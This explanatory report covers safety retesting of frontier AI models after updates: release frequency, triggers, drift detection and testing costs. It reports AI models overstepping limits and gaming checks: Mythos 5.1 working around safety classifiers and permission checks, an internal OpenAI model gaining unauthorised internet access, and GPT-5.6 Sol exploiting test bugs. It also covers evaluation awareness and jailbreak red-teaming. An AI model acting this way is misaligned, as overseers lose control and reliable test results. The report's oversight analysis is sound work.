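# Safety Retesting of Frontier AI Models After Updates: Release Frequency, Triggers and Abbreviated Tests

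## What changes when an AI model is updated, and what a safety assessment tests

Safety retesting means repeating some or all of the safety tests on an AI model after its developer has changed it. The practice mainly concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day, which at the end of 2026 include OpenAI's GPT-6 family, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Before a major launch, developers of these models run a full assessment, which consists of the complete set of safety tests, tests of the protections around the model, and a written risk analysis. Later changes can be as large as a successor with a new name or as small as an edit to a paragraph of instructions that users never see. Each change raises the question of whether results from one version still hold for the next.

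### How a model reaches its users

A large language model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, that determine what text it produces in response to an input. Developers set the weights in two stages. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next fragment of text across a huge collection of web pages, code and other data. During post-training, developers turn this text predictor into an assistant, for instance by having people or other models grade its answers and adjusting the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Models learn to refuse dangerous requests largely during post-training.

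Training can run for months, and the developer saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, along the way. Testers may work with several checkpoints and with special variants. Testing a checkpoint from halfway through post-training means testing a somewhat different model from the one on sale. A system card is the document in which a developer reports a model's safety tests and their results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 mentions a "helpful-only" version without safeguards and specifies that results come from the final checkpoints unless otherwise stated.

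The developer builds a product around the weights. A system prompt gives the model standing instructions before each conversation. Tools let the model search the web or operate a computer, and a memory may carry facts from one conversation into the next. Safety classifiers, usually smaller models, screen requests and answers and block some of them. The two Claude models just mentioned show how much of a product can lie outside the weights, because their weights are identical. Fable 5.1 is open to everyone and has extra safeguards that block high-risk tasks in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5.1 is available to vetted users with some of those safeguards relaxed.

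### What can change after launch

A model's weights change when the developer does more post-training or starts again with a new pretraining run. This can affect any behaviour, including behaviour the developer did not intend to change.

A developer can change everything else in an AI product without changing the model's weights. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three such changes that Anthropic made to its coding agent in spring 2026. The company lowered the default amount of reasoning before an answer, cleared old reasoning from idle sessions, and added a system prompt line that capped the length of replies. When engineers later tested the prompt piece by piece, they found that this line lowered the result on one evaluation by 3%. The drop was in coding quality, but a system prompt can also affect safety results. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable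 answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than its recent models did, and that the safety instructions in the system prompt of its chat site, claude.ai, improved the results.

Giving a model new tools or new uses is a bigger change. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI (2026) added an appendix on "dots" to the system card of GPT-6 Astra, then its most capable broadly deployed model. Dots are always-on agents that run on GPT-6 Astra, so they have opportunities to do harm that a chatbot does not have.

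A less obvious change is to the number format in which a developer stores and multiplies a model's weights. Some formats take less memory but require rounding. The formats bfloat16 and float16 both use 16 bits but divide them differently between range and precision, while int8 stores each number as an 8-bit integer. *Hidden Reliability Risks in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how small rounding errors accumulate through a model's layers until they change its answer. Its method, PrecisionDiff, searches for inputs on which the same model gives different safety-relevant answers in two formats. Across five open models, the search succeeded 84.0% of the time on average between bfloat16 and float16, and 99.5% of the time between int16 and int8. Ordinary users presumably meet such disagreements far less often, because these rates come from a deliberate search, but attackers can search for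 them too.

Faults in the serving machinery can change a model's behaviour, and so can repairs. InfoQ (2025), a software news site, described three overlapping infrastructure bugs that lowered the quality of Claude's answers in 2025. One was a routing error involving the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. It affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) records a fix on 25 September, three days after the launch of GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, for a bug that had degraded their understanding of images. OpenAI advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations. Any safety test that used images processed by the faulty encoder would probably have understated what the models could do.

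### What the names of versions guarantee

Developers' version names are only a rough guide to how much a model has changed. A new model usually gets a new main number or a new name. A point release is a new version of an existing model with a small change in its number, as from GPT-6 Sol to GPT-6.1 Sol. But Fable 5.1 is numbered as a point release of Fable 5, even though Anthropic's card describes it as a configuration of "a new large language model" and runs to more than 200 pages.

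Programmers who build on a model choose it by an identifier. A dated snapshot, such as claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929, always refers to the same weights, while an alias refers to whichever version is the latest. Google replaces the model behind its "latest" aliases with each new release and gives two weeks' notice by email. OpenAI's chat-latest alias refers to the model in ChatGPT, and the company moved it to new snapshots on 6 August and 7 October 2026. A test report that gives only an alias does not identify the weights the testers used.

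A model's behaviour can change even when its identifier stays the same. Anthropic has left dates out of its identifiers since the Claude 4.6 generation, but its *Model IDs and versioning* explains that an identifier such as claude-opus-4-6 still refers to a single snapshot whose weights and configuration never change. The request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic (the rules for picking each next word from the model's probabilities) can still be updated, which occasionally causes small differences in behaviour.

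A silent update is a change to a deployed model or its surrounding system that users are not told about. An announced update is not silent, even if the model keeps its name. For example, OpenAI (2026) updated GPT-5.5 Instant on 28 May 2026 without changing its version number, but announced the change in its release notes. Anthropic's 2025 routing error amounted to an unintended silent update.

### The parts of a full assessment

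Dangerous-capability tests measure whether a model could help someone cause severe harm, for example with a biological weapon or a cyberattack, or cause such harm itself. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, describes three methods. A relative assessment compares the new model's benchmark scores with those of a model that has already passed. A bottleneck assessment checks whether the model can provide one kind of help that experts believe an attacker would need to succeed, such as guiding a novice through laboratory work. In a threat simulation, people attempt a safe version of much of an attack, some with the model's help and some without, and testers compare how far the two groups get.

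Testers want to find the upper limit of what a model can do, so they use tools, prompting or fine-tuning to draw out its best performance, a process called elicitation. They also prefer a version that does not refuse requests. The results therefore depend mainly on the model's weights, and a new system prompt in a chat app barely affects them. But the results can go out of date even if the weights stay the same. OpenAI's safety policy, quoted in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do, because the software around models keeps improving.

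Of the tests in a safety assessment, safeguard tests depend most on the whole deployed system. Testers send harmful requests, try to trick the model into answering them, and attack the classifiers directly. A change to the system prompt, the filters or the weights can alter the outcome, so a result for Fable 5.1 is weak evidence about the safeguards on Mythos 5.1, even though the two share the same weights.

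Alignment tests examine whether a model acts against the intentions of its users and developer, such as by deceiving them or evading oversight. The model's dispositions are stored in its weights, but whether they show in its behavior depends on the setting. While monitoring its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found rare cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks. A test without any permission checks could not have revealed that behavior. A small test would probably have missed it too, because the cases made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. At a rate of one in 10,000, a run of 1,000 trials finds no cases about nine times in ten. Some models can also tell that they are being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, and a model that behaves well only under test can pass every version of the test.

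These tests also reveal regressions, which are behaviours that are worse in the new version than in an older one. Whether a model has regressed can depend on which older model it is compared with. On Anthropic's automated audit of misaligned behaviour, Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than Claude Opus 5 but better than Mythos 5, its predecessor by name.

Evaluators outside the developer also test for some of the same things. Anthropic ran most evaluations of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 itself and gave outside evaluators different iterations of the models. Each outside evaluator received iterations with harmlessness training, iterations without it, or both, and its findings apply to the iterations it received.

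The written report combines the evidence into a judgement about risk. Since 2026, Anthropic has published a Risk Report on all its covered models every three to six months, in addition to system cards. The judgement about risk can change for reasons that have little to do with the latest weights. In its September 2026 card, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", and attributed the change to greater uncertainty after disclosures of incidents during cybersecurity evaluations.

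### Three ways to schedule testing

A developer can run a full assessment at every release, at fixed intervals, or when a stated condition, called a trigger, is met. One possible trigger is a large enough gain in capability since the reference model, the last version that received a full assessment. One measure of that gain is effective compute, the increase in training compute that would have produced the same improvement. Existing policies mix these approaches. In the policies METR collected, Google DeepMind requires a risk assessment for the first outside deployment of a new frontier model and for later versions with meaningful new capabilities, while Naver, a South Korean internet company, aims to test quarterly, or sooner if performance has risen sixfold.

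This example follows an imaginary model, Heron 4, through one year. Here, a fourfold gain in effective compute over the reference model triggers retesting.

| Date | Change | Full assessment at every numbered release | Full assessment on the trigger | Full assessment every six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 January | Heron 4 launches | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 20 February | New system prompt in the chat app | No | No | No |
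| 15 March | More post-training under the same name, with almost no gain in capability | No | No | No |
| 5 May | Web browser and long-term memory | No | No | No |
| 8 June | Heron 4.1, at 1.7 times the effective compute of Heron 4 | Yes | No | No |
| 10 July | None | No | No | Yes |
| 12 August | Number format with fewer bits | No | No | No |
| 14 September | Heron 4.2, at 2.9 times | Yes | No | No |
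| 20 November | Heron 4.3, at 4.9 times | Yes | Yes | No |

Testing at every numbered release requires four full assessments, and the main argument against it is the cost of each one. It also lets whoever picks the version numbers decide when testing happens. The March update changes the weights but goes untested because the model's name stays the same, and the browser isn't tested until June, when the tests of Heron 4.1 can include it.

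The trigger fires only once after launch, in November, and only because the developer measures against a fixed reference. Each point release is about 1.7 times its predecessor, so comparing each version with the previous one would never show a fourfold gain, even though the total gain over the year is nearly fivefold. The trigger in this example also misses the browser, the memory and the new number format, because none of them counts as training compute. Somebody also has to measure the gain at each release. In practice, a trigger therefore needs an abbreviated retest alongside it, a smaller set of tests that relies partly on results from an earlier version. According to the Frontier Model Forum, relative assessments, which are mostly automated, are often sufficient for models that show only incremental improvement.

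Testing at fixed intervals does not depend on anyone noticing a change. The July round tests the product as it is at that point, including the prompt, browser and memory from the spring. But Heron 4.2 is released in September and replaced in November, so it never receives a full assessment. Heron 4.3, the most capable model in the line, is in use for seven weeks before the next round in January.

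If each change counts as a new configuration, people use eight versions of Heron during the year. Even under the strictest of the three schedules, the developer relies on another version's test results for four of them. How well those results carry over depends on what changed. After the new system prompt in February, the dangerous-capability results from January should still hold, because the weights are the same and the testers were looking for the model's upper limit without the app's instructions. The safeguard results are less certain, because part of what they were based on has changed. After Heron 4.2, no earlier results carry over automatically, and the developer has to argue that the new version is similar enough to the old one for them to apply.

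Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 contains an argument of this type. Opus 5 is not more capable overall than Fable 5, Anthropic had already judged Fable 5 to pose very low alignment risk, and tests of Opus 5 found no new worrying alignment properties. Because of the capability comparison, much of the argument can rest on the earlier judgment of Fable 5. But a weaker model may still have worse dispositions, so the finding about Opus 5's alignment properties is only as reliable as the new tests. Comparisons like this also require both models to take the same tests. When OpenAI revised some of its alignment evaluations in September 2026, it tested GPT-6 Astra with the new versions and added the results to a system card that was less than three weeks old.

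## How often released models change: release records and outside measurements

The imaginary Heron 4 went through eight configurations in a year, but real developers publish changes more often. The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, analysed 143 model updates from the changelogs (dated public lists of changes) of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI. The updates run from October 2023 to January 2025, an average of one every 17 days per company, or about 21 a year. Each company had several models in service, so any single model changed less often.

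### What the changelogs record

In its article *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption*, The Future Society sorted the updates into eight types and related each type to the sources of systemic risk in the EU's AI Act and its accompanying code of practice. Systemic risk is the law's term for large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models. The article discusses several kinds of update, including greater capabilities (longer outputs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet), new features (web search in Mistral's chat app), new platforms (the Gemini app on iPhones), minor performance improvements, changes to developer tools, and safety enhancements.

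By this method, 61.1% of updates could increase systemic risk, while only 4.8% focused on safety and security. Neither percentage gives a whole number of updates out of 143, so the study probably calculated them from a different total, perhaps because one update could count under several types.

The 61.1% figure is based on judgements about what kinds of change could do, not on tests of the models. It counts wider deployment as a source of risk, so it can include an iPhone app even if the underlying model is unchanged. That is reasonable for thinking about risk to society, but it is a poor guide to which tests a developer should repeat. A new app might need new safeguard tests, but it would give no reason to retest the model's knowledge of biology. The 4.8% figure is also easy to over-interpret. A developer can include safety training in an update that it advertises for something else, and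 because attackers read changelogs, it has good reason not to publish every change to its filters.

In the study's benchmark comparison, updated models were on average 10.2% more accurate on graduate-level questions than at their initial release, and 32.3% more accurate on mathematical reasoning. It is unclear from the article whether these are relative gains or percentage points. From a starting score of 50%, a 10% relative gain would give 55%, and a ten-point gain would give 60%. Either way, the figures cover all of a model's updates since launch, so each update may have been small, as with Heron's point releases.

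A more basic limitation of changelogs as evidence is that they contain only what the developer knew and chose to publish. They leave out silent updates and side effects the developer had not noticed, as with the April 2025 GPT-4o update that made ChatGPT flatter its users. The entries also aren't comparable units. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* for 18 August 2026 list a revision of the Model Spec, the document that sets out how the company's models should behave, covering matters such as relationships with teenage users and questions that rest on false premises. The revision may well shape later training, but it is a change to a document, and it appears in the same list as the launch of GPT-5.6 Sol.

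### Matching scrutiny to the type of update

The Future Society wants scrutiny to depend on the type of update. Updates that expand capabilities, introduce features or bring a model to new platforms would trigger a comprehensive risk assessment. Minor performance improvements and changes to developer tools would get a simplified assessment or none, and policy would encourage safety enhancements. Its article compares this with aircraft and medical devices, where a substantial modification leads to a targeted reassessment.

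The first group is large, since new features, greater capabilities and wider deployment are also the factors behind the 61.1%. If the proportions held, each of the five companies would need about 13 comprehensive assessments a year, or more than one a month. That is frequent for a scheme meant to spare developers needless work. Narrowing the first group would reduce the burden, for example by exempting new platforms where the model and its safeguards stay the same.

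The developer also has to classify an update before it knows what the update does. Post-training that it describes as a minor improvement can change behaviour nobody meant to change, and the article warns that significant capability jumps could go without proper review. Developers therefore seem to need some measurement of every update that changes the weights, including those that end up exempt. The article recommends that developers and policymakers set clear thresholds for new assessments, standardise public documentation for all model changes, and monitor how updates affect behaviour over time, which would partly meet this need.

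### Release counts for 2025 and 2026

Launches of new models are easier to count than updates, though the total depends on what counts as a launch. The table below counts the dates when a company first offered outside users a general-purpose text model under a new name or number. Models a company released on the same day count as one launch, and previews count as launches. The table excludes open-weight models, models specialised for images, voice, coding or cybersecurity, and new versions released under an old number.

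| Developer and period | Launches counted | Number | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | o3-mini (31 January), GPT-4.5 (27 February), GPT-4.1 (14 April), o3 and o4-mini (16 April), o3-pro (10 June), GPT-5 (7 August), GPT-5.1 (12 November), GPT-5.2 (11 December) | 8 | 45 days |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (24 February), Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 (22 May), Opus 4.1 (5 August), Sonnet 4.5 (29 September), Haiku 4.5 (15 October), Opus 4.5 (24 November) | 6 | 55 days |
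| Google, 2025 | Gemini 2.0 Pro and Flash-Lite (5 February), 2.5 Pro (25 March), 2.5 Flash (17 April), 2.5 Flash-Lite (17 June), 3 Pro (18 November), 3 Flash (17 December) | 6 | 63 days |
| OpenAI, 22 September to 17 November 2026 | GPT-6 Sol and Luna (22 September), GPT-6.1 Sol (29 September), GPT-6.1 Terra (26 October), GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol (17 November) | 4 | 19 days |
| Anthropic, 24 July to 9 November 2026 | Opus 5 (24 July), Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September), Opus 5.5 (before 28 September), Sonnet 5.5 (28 September), Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 (9 November) | At least 5 | At most 27 days |

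The 2025 dates come from the companies' launch announcements. The dates of OpenAI's later launches in autumn 2026 come from endoflife.date's *OpenAI API models*, an independent list. OpenAI gives the same date for GPT-6.1 Sol in its own notes. Anthropic's dates come from its *Release notes* for its apps and its *Claude Platform release notes* for programmers.

Launches came roughly twice as often in these months of 2026 as in 2025. But the 2026 periods are short, and each begins and ends with a launch, so I would not estimate an annual rate from them.

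Both companies also sell more product lines than before, which raises the number of launches without making any one model change faster. OpenAI released versions in its Sol line on 9 July, 22 September, 29 September and 17 November, about six weeks apart on average.

Two launches can be closer together than the averages suggest. OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol seven days after GPT-6 Sol and advertised it as nearly as intelligent as Astra, its top model, at a fifth of the price. This is an awkward case for anyone who decides on testing by version number, because a 0.1 update moved the model close to the top of the company's range.

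A different counting rule would give different results. Including GPT-6 Cyber, two image models and a voice model would give OpenAI seven launch dates in 58 days for the autumn and bring the average gap below ten days. Counting every change in weights would add the snapshot that OpenAI put behind its chat-latest alias on 7 October. It would also add Google's new previews of Gemini 2.5 Pro on 6 May and 5 June 2025, which kept the old version number.

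### Anthropic's pause on general release

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed laws to slow frontier AI and described steps the company had already taken. Two of these steps are easy to confuse, and some press coverage treated them as one.

In a passage quoted in CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), Amodei writes that Anthropic recently paused the general release of new frontier models, and pushed back some launches, "until we can improve our misuse classifiers". He gives a condition for ending the pause but no date. Eadicicco (2026) describes the pause in the same way in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

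The other is Anthropic's decision to move the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve the security of its weights and the quality of its alignment. Amodei called the decision proactive and said no security incident had prompted it (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Smaller-scale research continues and will make up some of the lost time, according to the TechCrunch report reposted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026).

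The six-week delay was to training. CyberScoop reported it as a delay to the release, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, presented the training delay as a pause in release. A model whose pretraining starts in January would not have been ready for release anyway.

The release pause, as worded, covers general release and new frontier models. It allows releases to vetted customers and updates to models already on sale, such as Fable 5.2, which went on sale three weeks before the essay appeared. Anthropic can still change that model's system prompt, tools and classifiers. The purpose of the pause is to improve the classifiers, so they are likely to change while it lasts.

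A developer can keep releasing models while it pauses training, as OpenAI did in September. Lotz reports that OpenAI delayed training of its most powerful models after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access. By OpenAI's account, the pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October. The company released GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol during that period.

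Release records also miss part of the period in which a model could do harm, because staff can use a model for weeks before the public sees it, and some models never go on sale. Amodei mentions that Anthropic delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model and limited its use while testing continued.

### ChatGPT in 2023 and the meaning of drift

Outsiders can test a model for changes themselves, without relying on a changelog. In the best-known early attempt, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou gave the same tasks to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In the first version of the study, GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and the share of its programming answers that ran without edits fell from 52% to 10%. Many users took this as proof that OpenAI had made its model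 worse.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, objected that a change in behaviour does not necessarily mean a loss of capability. Every number in the first test was prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100% and one that always answered "composite" would have scored zero. After testing composite numbers, they concluded that the model had mostly swapped one habitual guess for another. The programming result came about because the June version put formatting marks around its code, and the researchers' test tried to run the marks as well.

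The objection was right about the code, because the June answers did better than the March ones once the marks were removed. It was only partly right about the primes. When Chen, Zaharia and Zou repeated the test with equal numbers of primes and composites, accuracy still fell from 84% to 51%, about the same as guessing at random. They linked the fall to the June version's weaker response to a request to reason step by step. Better prompting might have recovered the ability, but a user who kept the old prompt would still have got worse answers.

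When an update changes a model's default behavior, earlier results from safeguard and alignment tests may no longer hold, even if those from dangerous-capability tests still do.

### How a statistical test detects a change

A service usually picks each token (a word or piece of a word) at random according to the model's probabilities, so the same model can give different answers to the same prompt. Because one changed answer doesn't show that the model has changed, a tester has to compare sets of answers.

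Suppose a tester asks a service to name a colour 200 times in January, and 120 of the answers are "blue". In February the tester sends the identical request another 200 times and gets "blue" 90 times. The share has fallen from 60% to 45%. To find out whether chance could explain this, the tester:

1. assumes that nothing has changed, which would make the January and February labels meaningless;
2. mixes all 400 answers together and deals them at random into two piles of 200;
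3. records the difference in the share of "blue" between the piles, and repeats the dealing thousands of times;
4. counts how often the random piles differ by at least 15 percentage points.

Random piles would differ that much about four times in 1,000, so the tester has good reason to conclude that something changed. With 20 answers a month and the same percentages, random piles would differ that much about half the time, and the tester couldn't tell whether anything had changed.

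*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) states the problem formally. If θ₀ stands for the model's weights at the start and θ₁ for the weights at the time of the check, the tester chooses between two hypotheses:

H₀: θ₀ = θ₁ (the model has not changed)

H₁: θ₀ ≠ θ₁ (the model has changed)

A test for model changes can raise an alarm when nothing has changed (a false positive) or miss a real change (a false negative), and each query costs money. A tester who checks a service daily and accepts a 1% false-positive rate should expect three or four false alarms a year, and more if the checks cover many services. It is therefore sensible to confirm an alarm with a fresh sample.

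The notation is slightly more specific than the evidence supports, because an outsider sees only text, and a new system prompt can change the text while θ stays the same. An alarm therefore shows that something between the request and the answer has changed, but doesn't identify which part.

### Better tests and their costs

Counting one word wastes most of the information in an answer. *You've Changed* (2025) uses the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which compares whole distributions of a measured feature. If the feature were sentence length, the tester would work out, for every length x, the share of sentences no longer than x in each sample. Calling these shares F₁(x) and F₂(x), the test statistic is the largest gap between them:

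D = maxₓ |F₁(x) − F₂(x)|

The method also detected subtle prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in a model's input, and differences in the proportions of text from several models in a mixed sample. Mixtures are common because companies roll out updates gradually and requests can be misrouted, as 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests were in the worst hour of the 2025 fault. Detecting them can take many answers. If 16% of the colour requests went to the changed model, the overall share of "blue" would fall only from 60% to 57.6%. Detecting that drop four times in five, with a 5% false-positive rate, would require about 6,600 answers in each sample.

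Many companies sell access to open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. They can save money by compressing the weights, so the model a service runs may differ from the one it advertises. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) compares a sample of a service's answers with a sample from the published reference weights to test whether both come from the same distribution. The most successful version of the test measures how similar answers are within each sample and across the two, which should be equal if both samples come from the same model. With an average of ten answers per prompt, this version detected the median distortion 77.4% of the time. Of the 31 commercial services tested in the summer of 2024, all offering Meta's Llama models, 11 gave answers that differed statistically from those of Meta's published weights.

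A provider that recognises a test can cheat by sending the tester's queries to the genuine model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents a method designed to make this harder. The tester runs an authentic copy of the model, scores its answers to a prompt, and finds where the service's answer would rank among them. If the two models are the same, the service's answer is equally likely to take any rank, so the ranks should be spread evenly over many prompts. Ranks that cluster at one end indicate a different model. The queries can look like ordinary traffic because the test does not need to repeat one strange prompt hundreds of times. Zhu and colleagues tried the method against compressed models, harmful fine-tuning, jailbreak prompts and complete substitutions, and it detected more of them than earlier methods did with the same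 limited number of queries.

Some services return the probabilities of the next token along with the text, usually as logarithms called logprobs. These are far more informative than sampled answers. If an update lowered the probability of "blue" from 60% to 59.8%, a tester counting answers would need more than 900,000 in each sample to detect the change at the error rates used above. A tester who can read the probability would see the shift almost directly.

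Logprobs vary a little between requests even when the model is unchanged, so *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) averages them over repeated requests, each of which needs only one token of output. The method detected changes as small as a single step of fine-tuning, at about a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods. Its main weakness is that many services do not return logprobs. For those services, a tester can still save money by choosing prompts for which the model is almost equally likely to give either of two answers, since a small change in the weights is most likely to change the answers to those prompts.

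### Detection and the duty to retest

A duty to retest after a change is hard to enforce if only the developer knows when the model has changed. As *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* points out, regulators assess a model for compliance at the start and then assume the service keeps running the same model. Contracts and laws can require a company to announce changes, but somebody still has to detect the ones it doesn't announce.

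Outside tests could fill part of that gap. During a full assessment, evaluators could run a set of secret prompts on the version being tested and record the distribution of answers. Sending the same prompts to the public service at launch would show whether customers were getting the version that had passed. Repeating the check every week would give an approximate date for any later change, and the regulator could compare that date with the developer's changelog and ask about any change not listed. For closed models, this requires the developer's cooperation at the start, because outsiders cannot download reference weights and could otherwise compare the service only with its own earlier answers.

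An alarm would be a reason to ask questions but a poor trigger for a full assessment, because the most sensitive methods respond to a single step of fine-tuning and may also respond to a new number format or a change of hardware. Measuring the size of the change is of limited help. The formatting marks introduced in June 2023 altered nearly every programming answer without making the code worse, while an update that weakened refusals on one dangerous subject might leave nearly all other answers unchanged, and questions about colours would not reveal it. A monitor meant to check whether safety results still hold needs prompts close to those in the safety tests, including harmful requests, but the provider's classifiers may block those requests or its staff may suspend the account that sends them.

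This kind of monitoring also works only on services the tester can access. It cannot detect updates to a model that a company uses only for its own research. To detect those, a regulator would need inspectors inside the company or access to its internal records.

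## What a round of safety testing costs in money and time

When launches come three or four weeks apart, the cost of testing depends heavily on how much of a full assessment the developer has to repeat. For each version, it pays again for running the tests, reading the transcripts, giving outside testers time with the model and writing the report. Designing a test and building the software that runs it are, in principle, one-time costs. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) divides the costs of a 16,108-question set in the same way. Preparing a new question is a one-time job that software can largely do, while running the set on a new model takes from a few GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) to thousands, depending on the model.

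No developer seems to have published the total dollars or staff hours spent on a full assessment. The public figures cover only parts of an assessment, and they are much better for computing than for labor.

### Running the tests

The cost of a model's output is the easiest to find because developers sell output by the token. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) estimates costs from token counts and April 2025 list prices, while *EarlyEval* (2026) uses costs measured on a public leaderboard. *The Price of Progress* (2025) reports the cost of one long-document test, and *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) estimates the cost of a run that its researchers skipped.

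| Test | Model | Cost of one run | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking challenges) | GPT-4.5 | $197 | *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* |
| GAIA Level 3 (hard questions for an assistant with tools) | GPT-4.5 | $1,265 | *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* |
| SWE-bench Multimodal (software repair) | Costliest of three frontier models | Over $2,200 | *EarlyEval* |
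| ∞Bench (very long documents) | GPT-4 | $5,000 | *The Price of Progress* |
| Online Mind2Web (tasks on websites) | Claude Opus 4.1 | About $20,000, estimated | *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* |

The cost of testing depends as much on the model as on the test. Running the same GAIA questions cost $1,265 on GPT-4.5 and about $9 on DeepSeek-R1.

In this list, only Cybench resembles a dangerous-capability test. *Risky-Bench* (2026) estimates that a safety test of agents costs $50 to $500 per model for about 1,000 runs, using 100 million input tokens and 50 million output tokens. Some of these estimates look too low. At the prices the paper lists, that many tokens would cost $1,050 on Claude Haiku 4.5, about twice the $500 it gives. At the launch prices in OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), they would cost $2,000 on GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's flagship model of July 2026. A developer running its own model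 pays for hardware and electricity rather than the list price, so even a hundred tests of this size would probably cost it less than $200,000.

*The Price of Progress* finds that the price of a given level of performance has dropped dramatically, while the cost of running benchmarks has stayed constant or risen. This may be partly because stronger results take more tokens. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* finds that accuracy rose with token use on six of nine benchmarks. Safety testers trying to elicit a model's best performance therefore have little room to save on tokens.

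The largest computing figure is for automated red-teaming, in which software searches for jailbreaks, inputs that bypass a model's safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the company used the equivalent of over 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip to look for universal jailbreaks, which work on many different harmful requests. The search would take a thousand A100s about 29 days and cost about $1.05 million at an assumed rental price of $1.50 per chip per hour. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the cost of developing a state-of-the-art model at hundreds of millions of dollars, so even this search would cost about 1% of that or less.

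### Reading, attacking and repairing

People's time is harder to price, but we can roughly estimate the cost of reading everything the model wrote in the agent test above. Its 50 million output tokens come to about 37 million words. At 250 words a minute, one person would need about 2,500 hours to read them, more than a year of full-time work. At an assumed $100 an hour, the reading would cost $250,000, over a hundred times as much as generating the text on GPT-5.6 Sol.

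Testers therefore leave much of the grading to other models, but they still have to interpret the scores. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) summarises a case from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR measured how long a software task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete on its own, and detected an unusually high rate of cheating, such as exploiting bugs in the test environment. The result depended so heavily on how METR treated the cheating attempts that METR did not consider it robust. Repeating the test would not have settled this, and METR turned to other evaluation results and to incident reports from OpenAI.

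Outside testing is one of the few kinds of human work in safety testing that has public dates. OpenAI gave four private red-teaming organisations access to GPT-5.6 from 3 June 2026, 36 days before the general launch. Testers who have worked on several launches already know the company's rules and safeguards, so they have less to learn for each new model.

There are no public figures for what outside assessors are paid. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says the company offers all of them direct payment, subsidised use of its models or both, but gives no amounts. It also describes a cheaper arrangement, used for the open-weight model gpt-oss. Before releasing the model, OpenAI fine-tuned it to see how dangerous a malicious user could make it. Outside experts reviewed the methods and results but did not repeat the experiments, since few organisations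 outside the major AI companies have the infrastructure for them. The review still took several weeks.

Safeguard testing takes longer still because each successful attack leads to a fix that also has to be tested. In the first round of OpenAI's internal red-teaming, the best universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 10% of a set of hacking tasks with the safeguards on. OpenAI strengthened the safeguards and repeated the attack, which then failed every time. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found universal jailbreaks for hacking tasks in every round it ran, often within hours, and expects more testing to find similar ones. Testers therefore can't practically continue until they find no more jailbreaks, so somebody has to decide how much testing is enough.

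Some of this work must be repeated whenever the weights change. GPT-5.6 Sol and the mid-priced GPT-5.6 Terra have classifiers that monitor patterns inside the model as it computes an answer. These patterns differ between models, so OpenAI trains and tunes the classifiers separately for each one. A point release with new weights may need new classifiers, or at least a check that the old ones still work.

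### Tests wear out

Building a good test can take more expert time than running it. For TroubleshootingBench, which measures whether a model can find mistakes in laboratory procedures, OpenAI asked scientists with doctorates to write out 52 procedures they had used themselves, with three questions on each. Independent experts reviewed the material, and 12 scientists took the test to set a human baseline. Nineteen scientists did the same for another biology test.

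A developer can spread this cost over every model that takes the test, but only while the test still distinguishes stronger models from weaker ones. GPT-5.6 Sol scored slightly lower than its predecessor on TroubleshootingBench, and OpenAI suspects the test has reached its limit. OpenAI's hacking challenges became too easy even faster. After models had solved most of the original set, OpenAI chose 63 harder challenges that GPT-5.3-Codex had rarely solved, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 96.7% on them.

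The cost of designing tests therefore also recurs, at a rate that depends on how fast models improve rather than how often a company releases them. A replacement test adds to the running costs as well, because testers also have to run it on the reference model.

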